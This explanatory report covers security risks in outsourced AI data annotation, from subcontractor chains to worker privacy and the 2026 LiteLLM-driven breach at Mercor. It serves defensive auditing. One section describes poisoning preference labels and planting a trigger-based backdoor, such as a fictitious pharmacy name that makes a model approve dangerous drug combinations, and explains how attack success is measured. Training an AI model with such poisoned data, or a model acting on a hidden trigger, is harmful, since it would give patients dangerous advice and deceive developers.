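# Security of outsourced data annotation: vendors, subcontractors and AI training data

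## How AI developers buy labeled data

Data annotation means adding human judgments to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. Annotators, the people who do this work, once spent most of their time drawing boxes around cars in photographs or sorting sentences into categories. For the large language models behind chatbots, they now also write answers for a model to imitate, compare a model's answers, and set grading criteria. Many annotators have no direct relationship with the developer, the company that trains the model. The developer contracts with a data vendor, a firm that supplies human-made training data, and the vendor may pass part of the job to a subcontractor. The vendor is called tier one, its subcontractors tier two, and so on. Every firm in the chain sees some of the developer's material and affects what the developer receives, so a weakness at any of them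 can harm the developer.

### What changes hands

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer worth copying. For example, the prompt might come from a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A pharmacist would write that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, that paracetamol is the usual choice, and that the patient should check with the prescriber.

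A preference pair requires less writing. The developer's model produces two answers to the warfarin question, one approving a low dose of ibuprofen and the other warning of bleeding, and the pharmacist marks the warning as better. According to a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a typical sample contains the prompt, the two candidate answers and a label for the preferred one.

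Developers also buy rubrics, grading criteria that experts write for a particular question. A rubric for the warfarin question might award three points for naming the bleeding risk, two for offering a safer painkiller and one for sending the patient to the prescriber. A language model can then apply it to thousands of answers without the pharmacist's help. Demand has been moving toward this harder work. Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* describes a vendor whose experts devise scenarios, tasks and rubrics while software does much of the quality checking.

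The most elaborate product is the environment for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes attempts at a task and the training program reinforces those that score well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effects. An environment might be a working copy of Airbnb's website. Each task inside it consists of a prompt (find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates) and a grader, the program or rubric that scores the attempt. Their interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It counted more than 35 companies selling environments and found that some hire overseas developers to copy the sites.

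Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared sale. But if someone tampers with a task that a vendor sells to several developers, the same fault reaches all of them.

### How training uses it

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Most of what vendors sell is for the next stage, post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

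Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the demonstrations. The training program presents the warfarin prompt and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each successive word of the pharmacist's answer more probable. Lambert credits this stage with teaching format and the basic ability to follow instructions.

Developers usually use preference pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. In the usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator would choose the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two means about 88%. In the next stage, reinforcement learning,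 the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely, normally with a penalty if the language model drifts far from where it started. Annotators never read most of these answers, so their judgment reaches the language model only through the reward model's estimate of what they would prefer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. A developer can buy one set of pairs and use it for either method, but the choice matters after a compromise. The developer can test and retrain a reward model separately, whereas with DPO the effect of the pairs is only in the language model itself.

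Developers use environments in the newest of Lambert's stages. The model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that succeed. Barber and Denain found that developers also reuse successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and that the firms selling environments often cannot tell how a customer uses them. A developer may therefore use a single purchase to train a model in more than one way, and the vendor's paperwork will not show which.

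### The vendors

Buying annotation from firms predates chatbots. Developers used to rely on crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where freelancers pick up small tasks. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) reports that clients preferred annotation firms because the firms added project management, a contact person, quality control and non-disclosure agreements at an acceptable cost. The study is based on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 managers of annotation work in several countries and 12 engineers who depended on the results. Most of the annotators labeled images and video for self-driving cars, so the study describes an earlier phase of the business.

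AI developers now need experts such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to label data. These experts are harder to recruit than people who can outline a car in an image, and a single project may need several hundred of them. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing the large vendors offer is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

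Mercor shows how much this business can be worth. It started in 2023 as a recruiting company and by October 2025 managed 30,000 contractors, according to Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT's expertise is now valued at $10 billion*. A year later investors valued it at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that its chief executive, Brendan Foody, then claimed annualized revenue of $3 billion, which is twelve times the latest month's sales of $250 million. That is gross revenue, meaning everything customers pay, and contractors receive 60 to 70% of it, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

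Financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news site, put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete directly with one another.

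The Information reported that Handshake, once a job site for college graduates, reached nearly $1 billion in annualized gross revenue from AI training in 2026, up from $550 million in January of that year. Forbes values Surge AI at about $24 billion, according to NDTV. Turing and Labelbox compete for the same customers. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now also sell environments, according to Barber and Denain.

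Instead of buying preference labels from a vendor, developers can use a language model to produce them. The statistical survey cites UltraFeedback, a large public dataset made this way, as a broader and cheaper source than human annotators. Developers can also do the work in-house, which one founder told Barber and Denain had lately become much more common. This avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities private, but it can go badly. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes open anger in a unit of 6,500 people after Meta drafted elite engineers to label data. Engineers are also expensive annotators, and a developer that needs pharmacists will probably still need outside annotators.

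### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI was the best-known vendor when Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Google was planning to leave, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' sources said that Microsoft was also backing away and that Elon Musk's xAI wanted to exit.

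Customers feared that Meta could now benefit from what their labeling work revealed. To get labels, a developer often hands over proprietary data and gives annotators access to unreleased products, and anyone who reads a large batch of its prompts can work out what it is trying to improve. Among rival vendors, Turing's chief executive called neutrality essential and Handshake's said that demand had "tripled overnight", though both stood to win business by saying so.

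It is unclear how much of the customer exodus from Scale AI resulted from Meta's investment. Three of Reuters' sources said Google had already been spreading its work across more vendors for over a year. OpenAI's finance chief initially said the company would keep using Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed to Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, that OpenAI was ending the work. The spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment because OpenAI needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. Mint reports that Mercor's revenue quadrupled in the months after the deal, but SiliconANGLE (2025) says only that Scale's departing customers may have contributed to that growth. Meta's investment probably sped up a move toward expert vendors that had already started. The deal looks decisive for Google, whose plan to leave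 Scale covered all its key contracts.

In a press release, Scale AI (2026) still describes itself as underpinning model development at many of the major frontier labs. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US defense department as customers, but none of Meta's main rivals. It also notes that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, which limits Meta's formal control. But Alexandr Wang chairs Scale's board while serving as Meta's chief AI officer, and a rival worried about leaks would be more concerned about his two roles than about Meta's voting rights.

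### Theft and alteration

Google feared a loss of confidentiality, in which information reaches someone who should not have it. Meta later faced the same problem as a customer, and suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach there in March 2026. A thief who copies a batch of preference pairs does real damage, but the developer's own copy is unchanged and can still be used for training.

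The other concern is label integrity, which means that the delivered items are what qualified annotators produced under the instructions, with nothing altered, invented or selectively dropped. Integrity can fail without theft or an attacker. For example, an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answer to save time breaks it, even if the answer is right. A researcher at a young AI company asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs".

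A poisoned item is a training item that someone has altered or inserted to change how the model behaves. Someone could poison the warfarin pair just by switching the label so that the answer approving ibuprofen counts as the better one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a fixed underlying preference, and that the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label. A switched label in such a dataset looks the same as an honest mistake or an unusual opinion.

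Some attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger could be a rare phrase or the name of a product. For example, a model might give sound medical advice except when the prompt mentions one fictitious pharmacy, in which case it approves any combination of drugs. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a test prompt happened to name the pharmacy.

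Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behavior. If testers put the pharmacy's name into 500 prompts and the model approves a dangerous combination in 400 of them, the rate is 80%. They also need the rate on the same prompts without the name. If that rate is 75%, the model usually gives bad advice even without the trigger, which has added only 5 percentage points.

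### An illustrative purchase

The worked examples below all use the same hypothetical purchase. A developer orders 40,000 demonstrations and 200,000 preference pairs, and splits the order among three vendors to avoid depending on any one. Vendor A supplies 50%, vendor B 30% and vendor C 20%. Vendor B is short of staff, so it passes half of its work to a subcontractor, D, without telling the developer.

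| Who did the work | Whom the developer credits | Share of the order | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| B | B | 15% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| D | B | 15% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| C | C | 20% | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 100% | 40,000 | 200,000 |

The developer's records show three suppliers, with 12,000 demonstrations and 60,000 pairs from B. Half of those came from D, a subcontractor that the developer has never vetted and has no contract with. B delivers everything in one format under its own name, so the developer can't tell from the files which items came from D.

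## Finding out who does the labeling

A developer's records often name only the firm that invoices it. To secure the rest of the supply chain, the developer has to know which firms handled its data, where their annotators work, and what those annotators can see, copy and change. Most of the evidence on how these chains are set up comes from sociologists who visited annotation offices and interviewed workers.

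### How work moves down the chain

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers. They interviewed 24 people, including managers at larger annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and staff at a Berlin company that uses labeled images. They found that some annotation companies outsource parts of a large project when they lack the people to finish it, and their interviewees said such layers of subcontracting were common. They also found that nobody recorded who had taken part in the work or how they had decided on the labels.

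Some chains are much longer. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) covers data work in France, Madagascar, Egypt, Spain and Latin America, based on fieldwork between 2018 and 2022. It draws on 908 questionnaires from France, 294 from Madagascar and 2,428 from Spanish and Latin American workers, as well as interviews with several hundred people. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The work was for an American technology company, which had hired a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor to recruit, while a contractor in Italy handled day-to-day management. From its own contracts, the American company could have identified only the Chinese platform.

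The last step in a chain may be an informal group of people rather than a company. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found workers with good reputations on international platforms who took on tasks and handed them to relatives and friends, working from living rooms or cybercafes. The platform would have one account on file for several people.

A developer can also run the software itself and still not know who uses it. Microsoft has its own platform for small annotation tasks, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS). Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Work in Egypt* that workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. Microsoft may therefore have a detailed log of someone's work while the vendor holds that person's identity documents. Most questions in their survey drew 600 to 710 answers,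 and 385 respondents had worked on UHRS, more than on any other platform.

These studies show that hidden layers of subcontractors exist and how they form, but none estimates what share of annotation work firms subcontract. Miceli and colleagues studied companies willing to admit researchers, and most of the fieldwork predates the demand for expert annotators. A vendor that sells pharmacists' answers may subcontract less than one that sells labeled street scenes, or it may subcontract more because pharmacists are harder to find.

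### Why vendors pass work on and keep quiet

Annotation orders arrive in bursts. A vendor offered a large order with a short deadline can turn it down, hire people it will not need in two months, or subcontract to another firm. Large vendors compete on fast staffing, so turning down work is especially awkward for them.

A vendor that charges a fixed price per item also has an incentive to move the work somewhere cheaper, because it keeps the difference. Raymond and colleagues put average earnings among Egyptian data workers at $1.22 an hour, and the Buenos Aires company paid $1.70 in 2019. Expert work pays far more, but the same incentive applies.

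The vendor also has reasons not to mention the subcontractor. A developer that learns the name could hire the subcontractor directly and save the vendor's margin, or could object to its country or owner. Competitors would like to know where the vendor finds its staff.

Developers often add to the problem by giving projects codenames so that annotators can't tell whose unreleased model they are working on. This protects the product, but an annotator at a subcontractor who notices something wrong doesn't know which developer to warn. If each firm in the chain uses its own name for the job, an investigator also has trouble matching their records. Even without codenames, the people doing the labeling are told little about the project. Annotators in Sofia outlined damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client, and only the company's founder had even a vague idea of the intended product.

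Developers can know just as little about the work of a vendor they hired themselves. In 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet listing which websites Surge AI's gig workers should use and which they should avoid while working on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had been unaware of the document and that the vendor had made it, according to the excerpt in Price (2025), *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*. The choice of sources can affect thousands of answers, so a developer should know who writes the workers' instructions as well as who does the labeling.

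### The Roomba photographs

Data can surface far from the company that collected it, as images from a robot vacuum show. From 2019 onward, iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, recruited people to run test versions in their homes. Pictures from the vacuums' front-facing cameras went to iRobot's servers. The company sent images to annotation firms for workers to label the furniture and other objects a vacuum has to recognize. Security Intelligence's *Why robot vacuums have cameras* reports that Scale AI received more than 2 million images and that other annotation firms received an unknown number.

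Scale used contract workers around the world. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labeled objects in pictures of home interiors, some of which showed people's faces. The workers posted at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they discussed their work, including pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet. Someone later gave the images to MIT Technology Review, which published its investigation in December 2022. iRobot ended its contract with Scale shortly after the reporters asked about the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

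iRobot had promised testers that it would vet outside vendors for privacy and data security and bind them to strict confidentiality. The test agreements that MIT Technology Review obtained never said that other people would look at the pictures. iRobot replied that tests involving annotation had their own specific terms, and that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements.

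iRobot already knew that it was using Scale, so a list of suppliers would not have prevented the leak. iRobot also needed to control what a worker in Venezuela could do with an image on the screen. One tester, who works in IT at a bank, criticized storage and controls that had "allowed a contractor to export the data". The Roomba leak was a loss of confidentiality, and nobody has reported that the workers falsified labels. But the workers were supplying training data, so iRobot depended on them for label integrity too.

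### Meta's smart glasses

A similar case came out in February 2026. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten that they had been labeling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the footage showed people having sex, undressing and handling bank details. The newspapers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. Meta says that its privacy notice discloses human review and that it filters footage first, for example by blurring faces, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open?* explains, but blurring faces does not hide bank details.

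Meta had hired Sama and knew where its annotators were, but Meta's customers didn't. The public learned what the footage contained from the annotators, which gives developers a good reason to talk to annotators before a journalist does. But Meta ended Sama's contract less than two months after the report, and on April 16 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Whatever the true reason, annotators elsewhere may conclude that they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

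### Building the map

The developer starts with a table that has one row for every firm that handles the data. Each row lists the firm's tier, the firm that hired it, its owners, the countries where its annotators work, the tools they use and the data they can reach. The table includes owners because they can change during a contract, as Scale's customers learned when Meta bought a stake in the company. The entry for data access should record whether annotators can download or copy items, and whether anyone at the firm can edit them after review.

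Vendors fill in the first version of the table, and the developer then asks each listed firm whom it has hired. The contract must entitle the developer to these answers. The developer should also compare the rows for different vendors. If two of them use the same subcontractor, splitting an order between them gives less protection than it seems to.

A table of firms doesn't show who made a particular item, so every item also needs an annotator ID and a firm ID. The annotator ID is a random code that stays the same for one person across batches and projects. It is pseudonymous, meaning that it contains no name but someone holds the key linking it to the person. The firm ID must identify the firm that engaged the annotator, even if another firm uploads the file. Without that rule, vendor B could put its own ID on everything D produced and claim to have complied. A vendor could also enter false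 IDs, so signed item records are useful.

One annotator ID per item may not be enough. At the Buenos Aires company, reviewers confirmed or corrected annotators' work, and disputed labels went from the reviewer to a team leader, then to quality assurance and then to the client. Each item should therefore carry the ID of everyone who changed or approved its label. Miceli and colleagues also advise clients to record the instructions they gave, the platform they used and the procedure for settling ambiguities. With those records, a developer can distinguish a suspicious change from an ordinary correction.

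### Comparing the records

The developer then checks whether the people the vendor declared could have done the work it delivered. Much of the information for this check already exists. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed two annotation centers in India between June and August 2022 and found that the centers routinely counted tasks, working time, performance and quality. They warn that such counts are partial and reflect what the client chose to measure. Time spent discussing a hard case may not be recorded, for example, so a gap between two records is a reason to ask questions but does not prove deceit.

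In the illustrative purchase, vendor B delivers 12,000 demonstrations and 60,000 preference pairs. Suppose that a demonstration takes 45 minutes and a pair takes 6 minutes, figures the developer has taken from vendor A's logs for the same kind of work. B's delivery then represents:

12,000 × 0.75 hours + 60,000 × 0.1 hours = 9,000 + 6,000 = 15,000 hours

B has declared 50 annotators who each worked 25 hours a week for six weeks, or 50 × 25 × 6 = 7,500 hours. That is half of what the delivery required. To do the work in that time, B's annotators would have had to work twice as fast as A's, finishing a demonstration in 22.5 minutes and a pair in 3 minutes. The developer can ask B who worked the other 7,500 hours.

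The developer compares this estimate with B's invoices, payroll and login records. If B billed for 15,000 hours but paid its own annotators for 7,500, its accounts should also contain a payment to D. What the login records show depends on how D's work reached B. Suppose D used 60 annotators who each worked 125 hours.

| How D did the work | What the developer would find |
|---|---|
| D's annotators had their own accounts in the developer's tool | 110 annotator IDs, though B declared 50 people |
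| D's annotators shared B's 50 accounts | An average of 300 hours per account, where B declared 150 |
| D used its own tool and B uploaded the results | 6,000 demonstrations and 30,000 pairs with no logged working time |

Shared accounts are the hardest of these to spot. Three hundred hours over six weeks is 50 hours a week, which one person could manage, and B might say its staff worked overtime. B would have more trouble explaining an account with two sessions open at once in different cities. The developer can see this only if it has the login times and locations, ideally from a tool it runs itself, because B could edit a log from its own tool before handing it over.

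Once B admits to using D, the developer adds D to the map as a tier-two firm and changes the firm ID on D's items. If D later reports a break-in, the developer can set aside 15% of the order for investigation. If the files had listed only B, the developer would have had to treat 30% of the order as suspect.

This check works well here because D did half of B's work. If D had done 5%, the gap would have been 750 hours out of 15,000, and an estimate of how long people take to write medical answers could easily be wrong by that much. Reconciling hours will catch a vendor that passes on a large part of an order, but it could miss a small, carefully chosen batch.

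### Talking to annotators

Annotators may not know which developer they are working for, but they usually know who pays them and whom they ask for help. An interviewer can first ask whose name is on the contract or payment, then ask which tool and device the annotator uses, who answers questions about the instructions, and whether anyone else logs in to the account. If several people at B turn to a supervisor who isn't on B's staff list, B may be using a subcontractor.

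The developer should choose whom to interview. Suppose all 110 people in the example have their own annotator IDs. If the developer picks five at random, the chance of missing D's 60 annotators entirely is:

(50/110) × (49/109) × (48/108) × (47/107) × (46/106) ≈ 1.7%

If B picks the five, it can easily make the chance 100%.

A language barrier can spoil an interview even when the vendor means well. In Sofia, the vendor's founder helped Miceli and colleagues select annotators to interview. Many of the annotators could follow instructions in English but could not describe their work in it, and in at least one interview a co-worker translated. A security interviewer should bring an independent interpreter, because an annotator is unlikely to accuse a supervisor through a colleague.

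Fear of losing work is a more serious obstacle. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. The interviewer should keep answers confidential from the vendor and avoid reporting details that would identify the speaker. That may mean waiting until several annotators have described the same practice before raising it with the vendor.

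### Rented accounts

The records at every step of the chain can match even when the wrong person is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how someone using the name Felix and a Kenyan phone number looked for a person in Spain to open an account on Outlier, an AI-training platform. Outlier checks a worker's identity document, address, phone number and tax number. Felix wanted to use the details of Bartolome, a resident of Spain, and connect through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary home internet connection. Felix would then appear to be a Spanish resident logging in from a home in Spain.

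If the deal goes through, the developer's map will list the right firm, a genuine identity document, one stable annotator ID and a believable number of hours. The developer will find nothing wrong during reconciliation, and Bartolome could sit for an interview. Only a check that ties the work to the person doing it, such as an unannounced video call during a session, has much chance of exposing the arrangement, and even that could fail because Bartolome might be at the keyboard that day.

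Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Internal documents showed that Scale had for years been fighting duplicate accounts and misuse of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. It had also barred users in some countries from certain projects to curb cheating. These bans remove some cheats but also give honest workers in those countries a reason to rent an account. Tubaro and colleagues saw something similar in Venezuela, where one platform limited workers to 10% of the tasks in international projects. Workers wrote scripts to get around the quota, and some used VPNs to fake their location.

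Payment records don't establish who did the labeling either. In the Egyptian survey, 120 respondents said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive money that platforms owed them. A payment to Dubai could therefore be for an annotator in Cairo who is working under her own name. If the developer treats every indirect payment as fraud, it will wrongly accuse many annotators who only have trouble getting paid.

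### Worker privacy

Stricter identity checks require vendors to collect more personal information about annotators, and vendors have handled such information badly. Scale left spreadsheets in public Google Docs that listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some of the files named people whom Scale had banned by mistake, and contractors said that anyone with the link could edit some documents.

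For most purposes the developer doesn't need annotators' names. It can group items by annotator ID, look for impossible hours and set aside one person's work without learning who that person is. The firm that engaged the annotator can keep the key that links IDs to names. But a firm under suspicion could withhold or alter the key, so the developer may prefer that an independent party hold a copy and release an identity only for a documented investigation.

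Pseudonyms also protect experts less than they protect people who label street scenes. If a vendor has one pharmacist in Iceland, an item marked with her profession and country identifies her to anyone who knows the team. The developer can replace the country with a region in the records most staff see, and keep the exact location in a restricted file. It should also set a date for deleting the key, because a permanent annotator ID gradually builds up a record of someone's whole working life. After that date, the developer can still remove everything the pharmacist wrote, but it can no longer ask her about it.

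## How a data vendor is compromised

An attacker who wants a developer's preference pairs can target the vendor, its subcontractor, or a company that makes software the vendor's engineers use, instead of the developer. The route determines what the attacker can reach at first and whether they can change files or only read them.

### Ways in

Stealing a credential is often enough to compromise a data vendor. A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a computer system, and a thief who uses one gets the same permissions as its owner. An annotator's login opens the tasks assigned to that annotator and lets the thief submit labels under the annotator's ID. A data engineer's cloud key might open the storage that holds every customer's finished batches. The thief may be able to write to that storage as well as read it, because the engineer's programs have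 to save the batches there.

Attackers can also compromise a vendor by poisoning one of its software dependencies. Programmers build on packages of ready-made code that they download from public repositories, and those packages depend on others. If an attacker slips malicious code into a popular package, every company that installs it runs that code with the permissions of the surrounding program. The attacker usually doesn't choose the vendor in advance, but compromises thousands of victims and then looks for valuable ones.

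An attacker can compromise a vendor without malware by bribing an employee or planting one. Someone could plant an annotator cheaply by renting one of the AI-training accounts offered on Facebook. The potential damage depends on the person's role. In the illustrative purchase, subcontractor D's 60 annotators produced 30,000 preference pairs, an average of 500 each, so one bribed annotator controls 0.25% of the 200,000 pairs in the order. A reviewer who can overrule ten annotators controls 2.5%, and that reviewer's changes look like ordinary corrections.

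A hostile owner can order staff to copy or alter data and then edit the logs. An honest owner could do the same under pressure from a government or a criminal. A vendor's ownership can also change during a contract, as Scale AI's customers found. Mercor had bought Deeptune, another AI-training startup, by July 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The purchase put Mercor in the supply chain of any company buying from Deeptune at the time.

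An attacker who breaches a poorly secured subcontractor gets the data it handles, and sometimes more. If the subcontractor's annotators log in through the vendor's accounts, a password stolen from the subcontractor gives the attacker access to everything those accounts can open on the vendor's systems.

A vendor can expose client data without a break-in. Scale AI kept confidential project files for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic. If outsiders can also edit such files, they could change the labeling instructions and cause honest annotators to produce wrong labels.

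### The LiteLLM attack

The March 2026 breach at Mercor began with a compromised software dependency and continued with stolen credentials. The dependency was LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. LiteLLM has nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

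The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's engineers used. On March 19 they published a malicious release of Trivy. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a version known to be safe, so its automated build system ran the malicious release.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe two other mistakes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step of the build shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new releases were stored there as permanent settings. The malicious scanner could therefore read them. The attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, without having to change LiteLLM's source code.

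Version 1.82.7 went up on March 24 at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). However, the security company Integrity360 reports in *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* that outside researchers discovered the malware at 11:48 and PyPI imposed the quarantine at 13:38. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check for exposure. A developer asking a vendor to search its installation records should use the 16:00 cutoff.

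The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program. The malware searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys engineers use to log in to remote computers. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. Integrity360 reports that the researchers noticed the malware only because the startup file kept launching copies of itself until their system crashed.

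Companies that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM were safe, as were users of its official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program with the versions of its dependencies already set. But a company could install the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because another package might download it automatically. A map of annotation firms would not have shown this risk, since neither LiteLLM's maker nor Trivy's labels data.

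### The break-in at Mercor

Attackers reportedly entered Mercor with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a private network that staff use to reach company systems, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). TeamPCP is the hacking group that researchers blame for the LiteLLM attack. Hartman also summarizes an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that the group automatically tests stolen keys and, within 24 hours of finding one that works, starts listing the victim's databases, storage and user permissions. A vendor that takes a week to replace its passwords would therefore probably be too late to prevent this.

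Mercor confirmed the incident around the start of April, calling itself "one of thousands of companies" hit by the LiteLLM attack. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors dated June 25, it wrote that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data. Mercor wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but six days is a long time against a group that starts exploring within a day. The letter also wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, which is what Trivy is, and customers need a more careful technical account.

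How much the intruder took is still uncertain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor has confirmed the theft but not that figure. Hartman lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but they don't establish the total, which an extortion gang has an incentive to exaggerate.

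About 72% of the claimed total was interviews and identity documents. Their exposure would seriously harm contractors, but developers worried more about what the rest might reveal. The breach may have exposed how AI companies select data, write labeling instructions and plan their training, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A competitor could learn more from this information than from a single dataset.

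Mercor later said that the breach had a limited effect on customer data because many customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's, Teiss reported in *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is plausible, but other customers may have had data on Mercor's platform. Mercor's projects can also use Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to TechInformed, so a developer could keep every preference pair on its own platform while annotators discussed the project and its instructions in Mercor's Slack.

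### How customers and contractors reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated, and Anthropic did not comment publicly in the first days, according to The Next Web. On April 23, a Meta spokesperson still described the work as paused, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Teiss reports that Meta has since ended the relationship.

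Pausing work with a vendor stops it from receiving more secrets but doesn't protect those already stolen. A pause does more for the integrity of the training data, because the developer can hold back recent batches until someone has checked them. OpenAI kept its training on schedule by continuing to rely on a vendor whose investigation was not finished. Neither company has published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta was too cautious or OpenAI too relaxed. Mercor kept growing, and in July Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers.

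Contractors began suing on April 1. By April 23, they had filed at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS. The suits allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some also challenge Mercor's ordinary business practices, including monitoring contractors' computers and using recorded interviews to train AI. One suit in Texas also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a compliance company facing allegations about its security certifications, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

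According to The Next Web, the first complaint covers more than 40,000 people. Mercor says the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be right, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor disputes the claims, and no ruling or settlement has been reported.

Independent contractors filed at least four of the California suits, according to HR Dive. Their lawyers will want to know whose passports and interviews the intruder copied, but they have little reason to find out whether anyone changed a developer's labels.

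### Whether anyone altered training data

The public evidence establishes theft and shows no sign that anyone altered training data. But Mercor wrote its June letter to tell people about their personal information, and such a letter would not normally discuss preference pairs. That it does not mention altered training data is therefore only weak evidence that none was altered.

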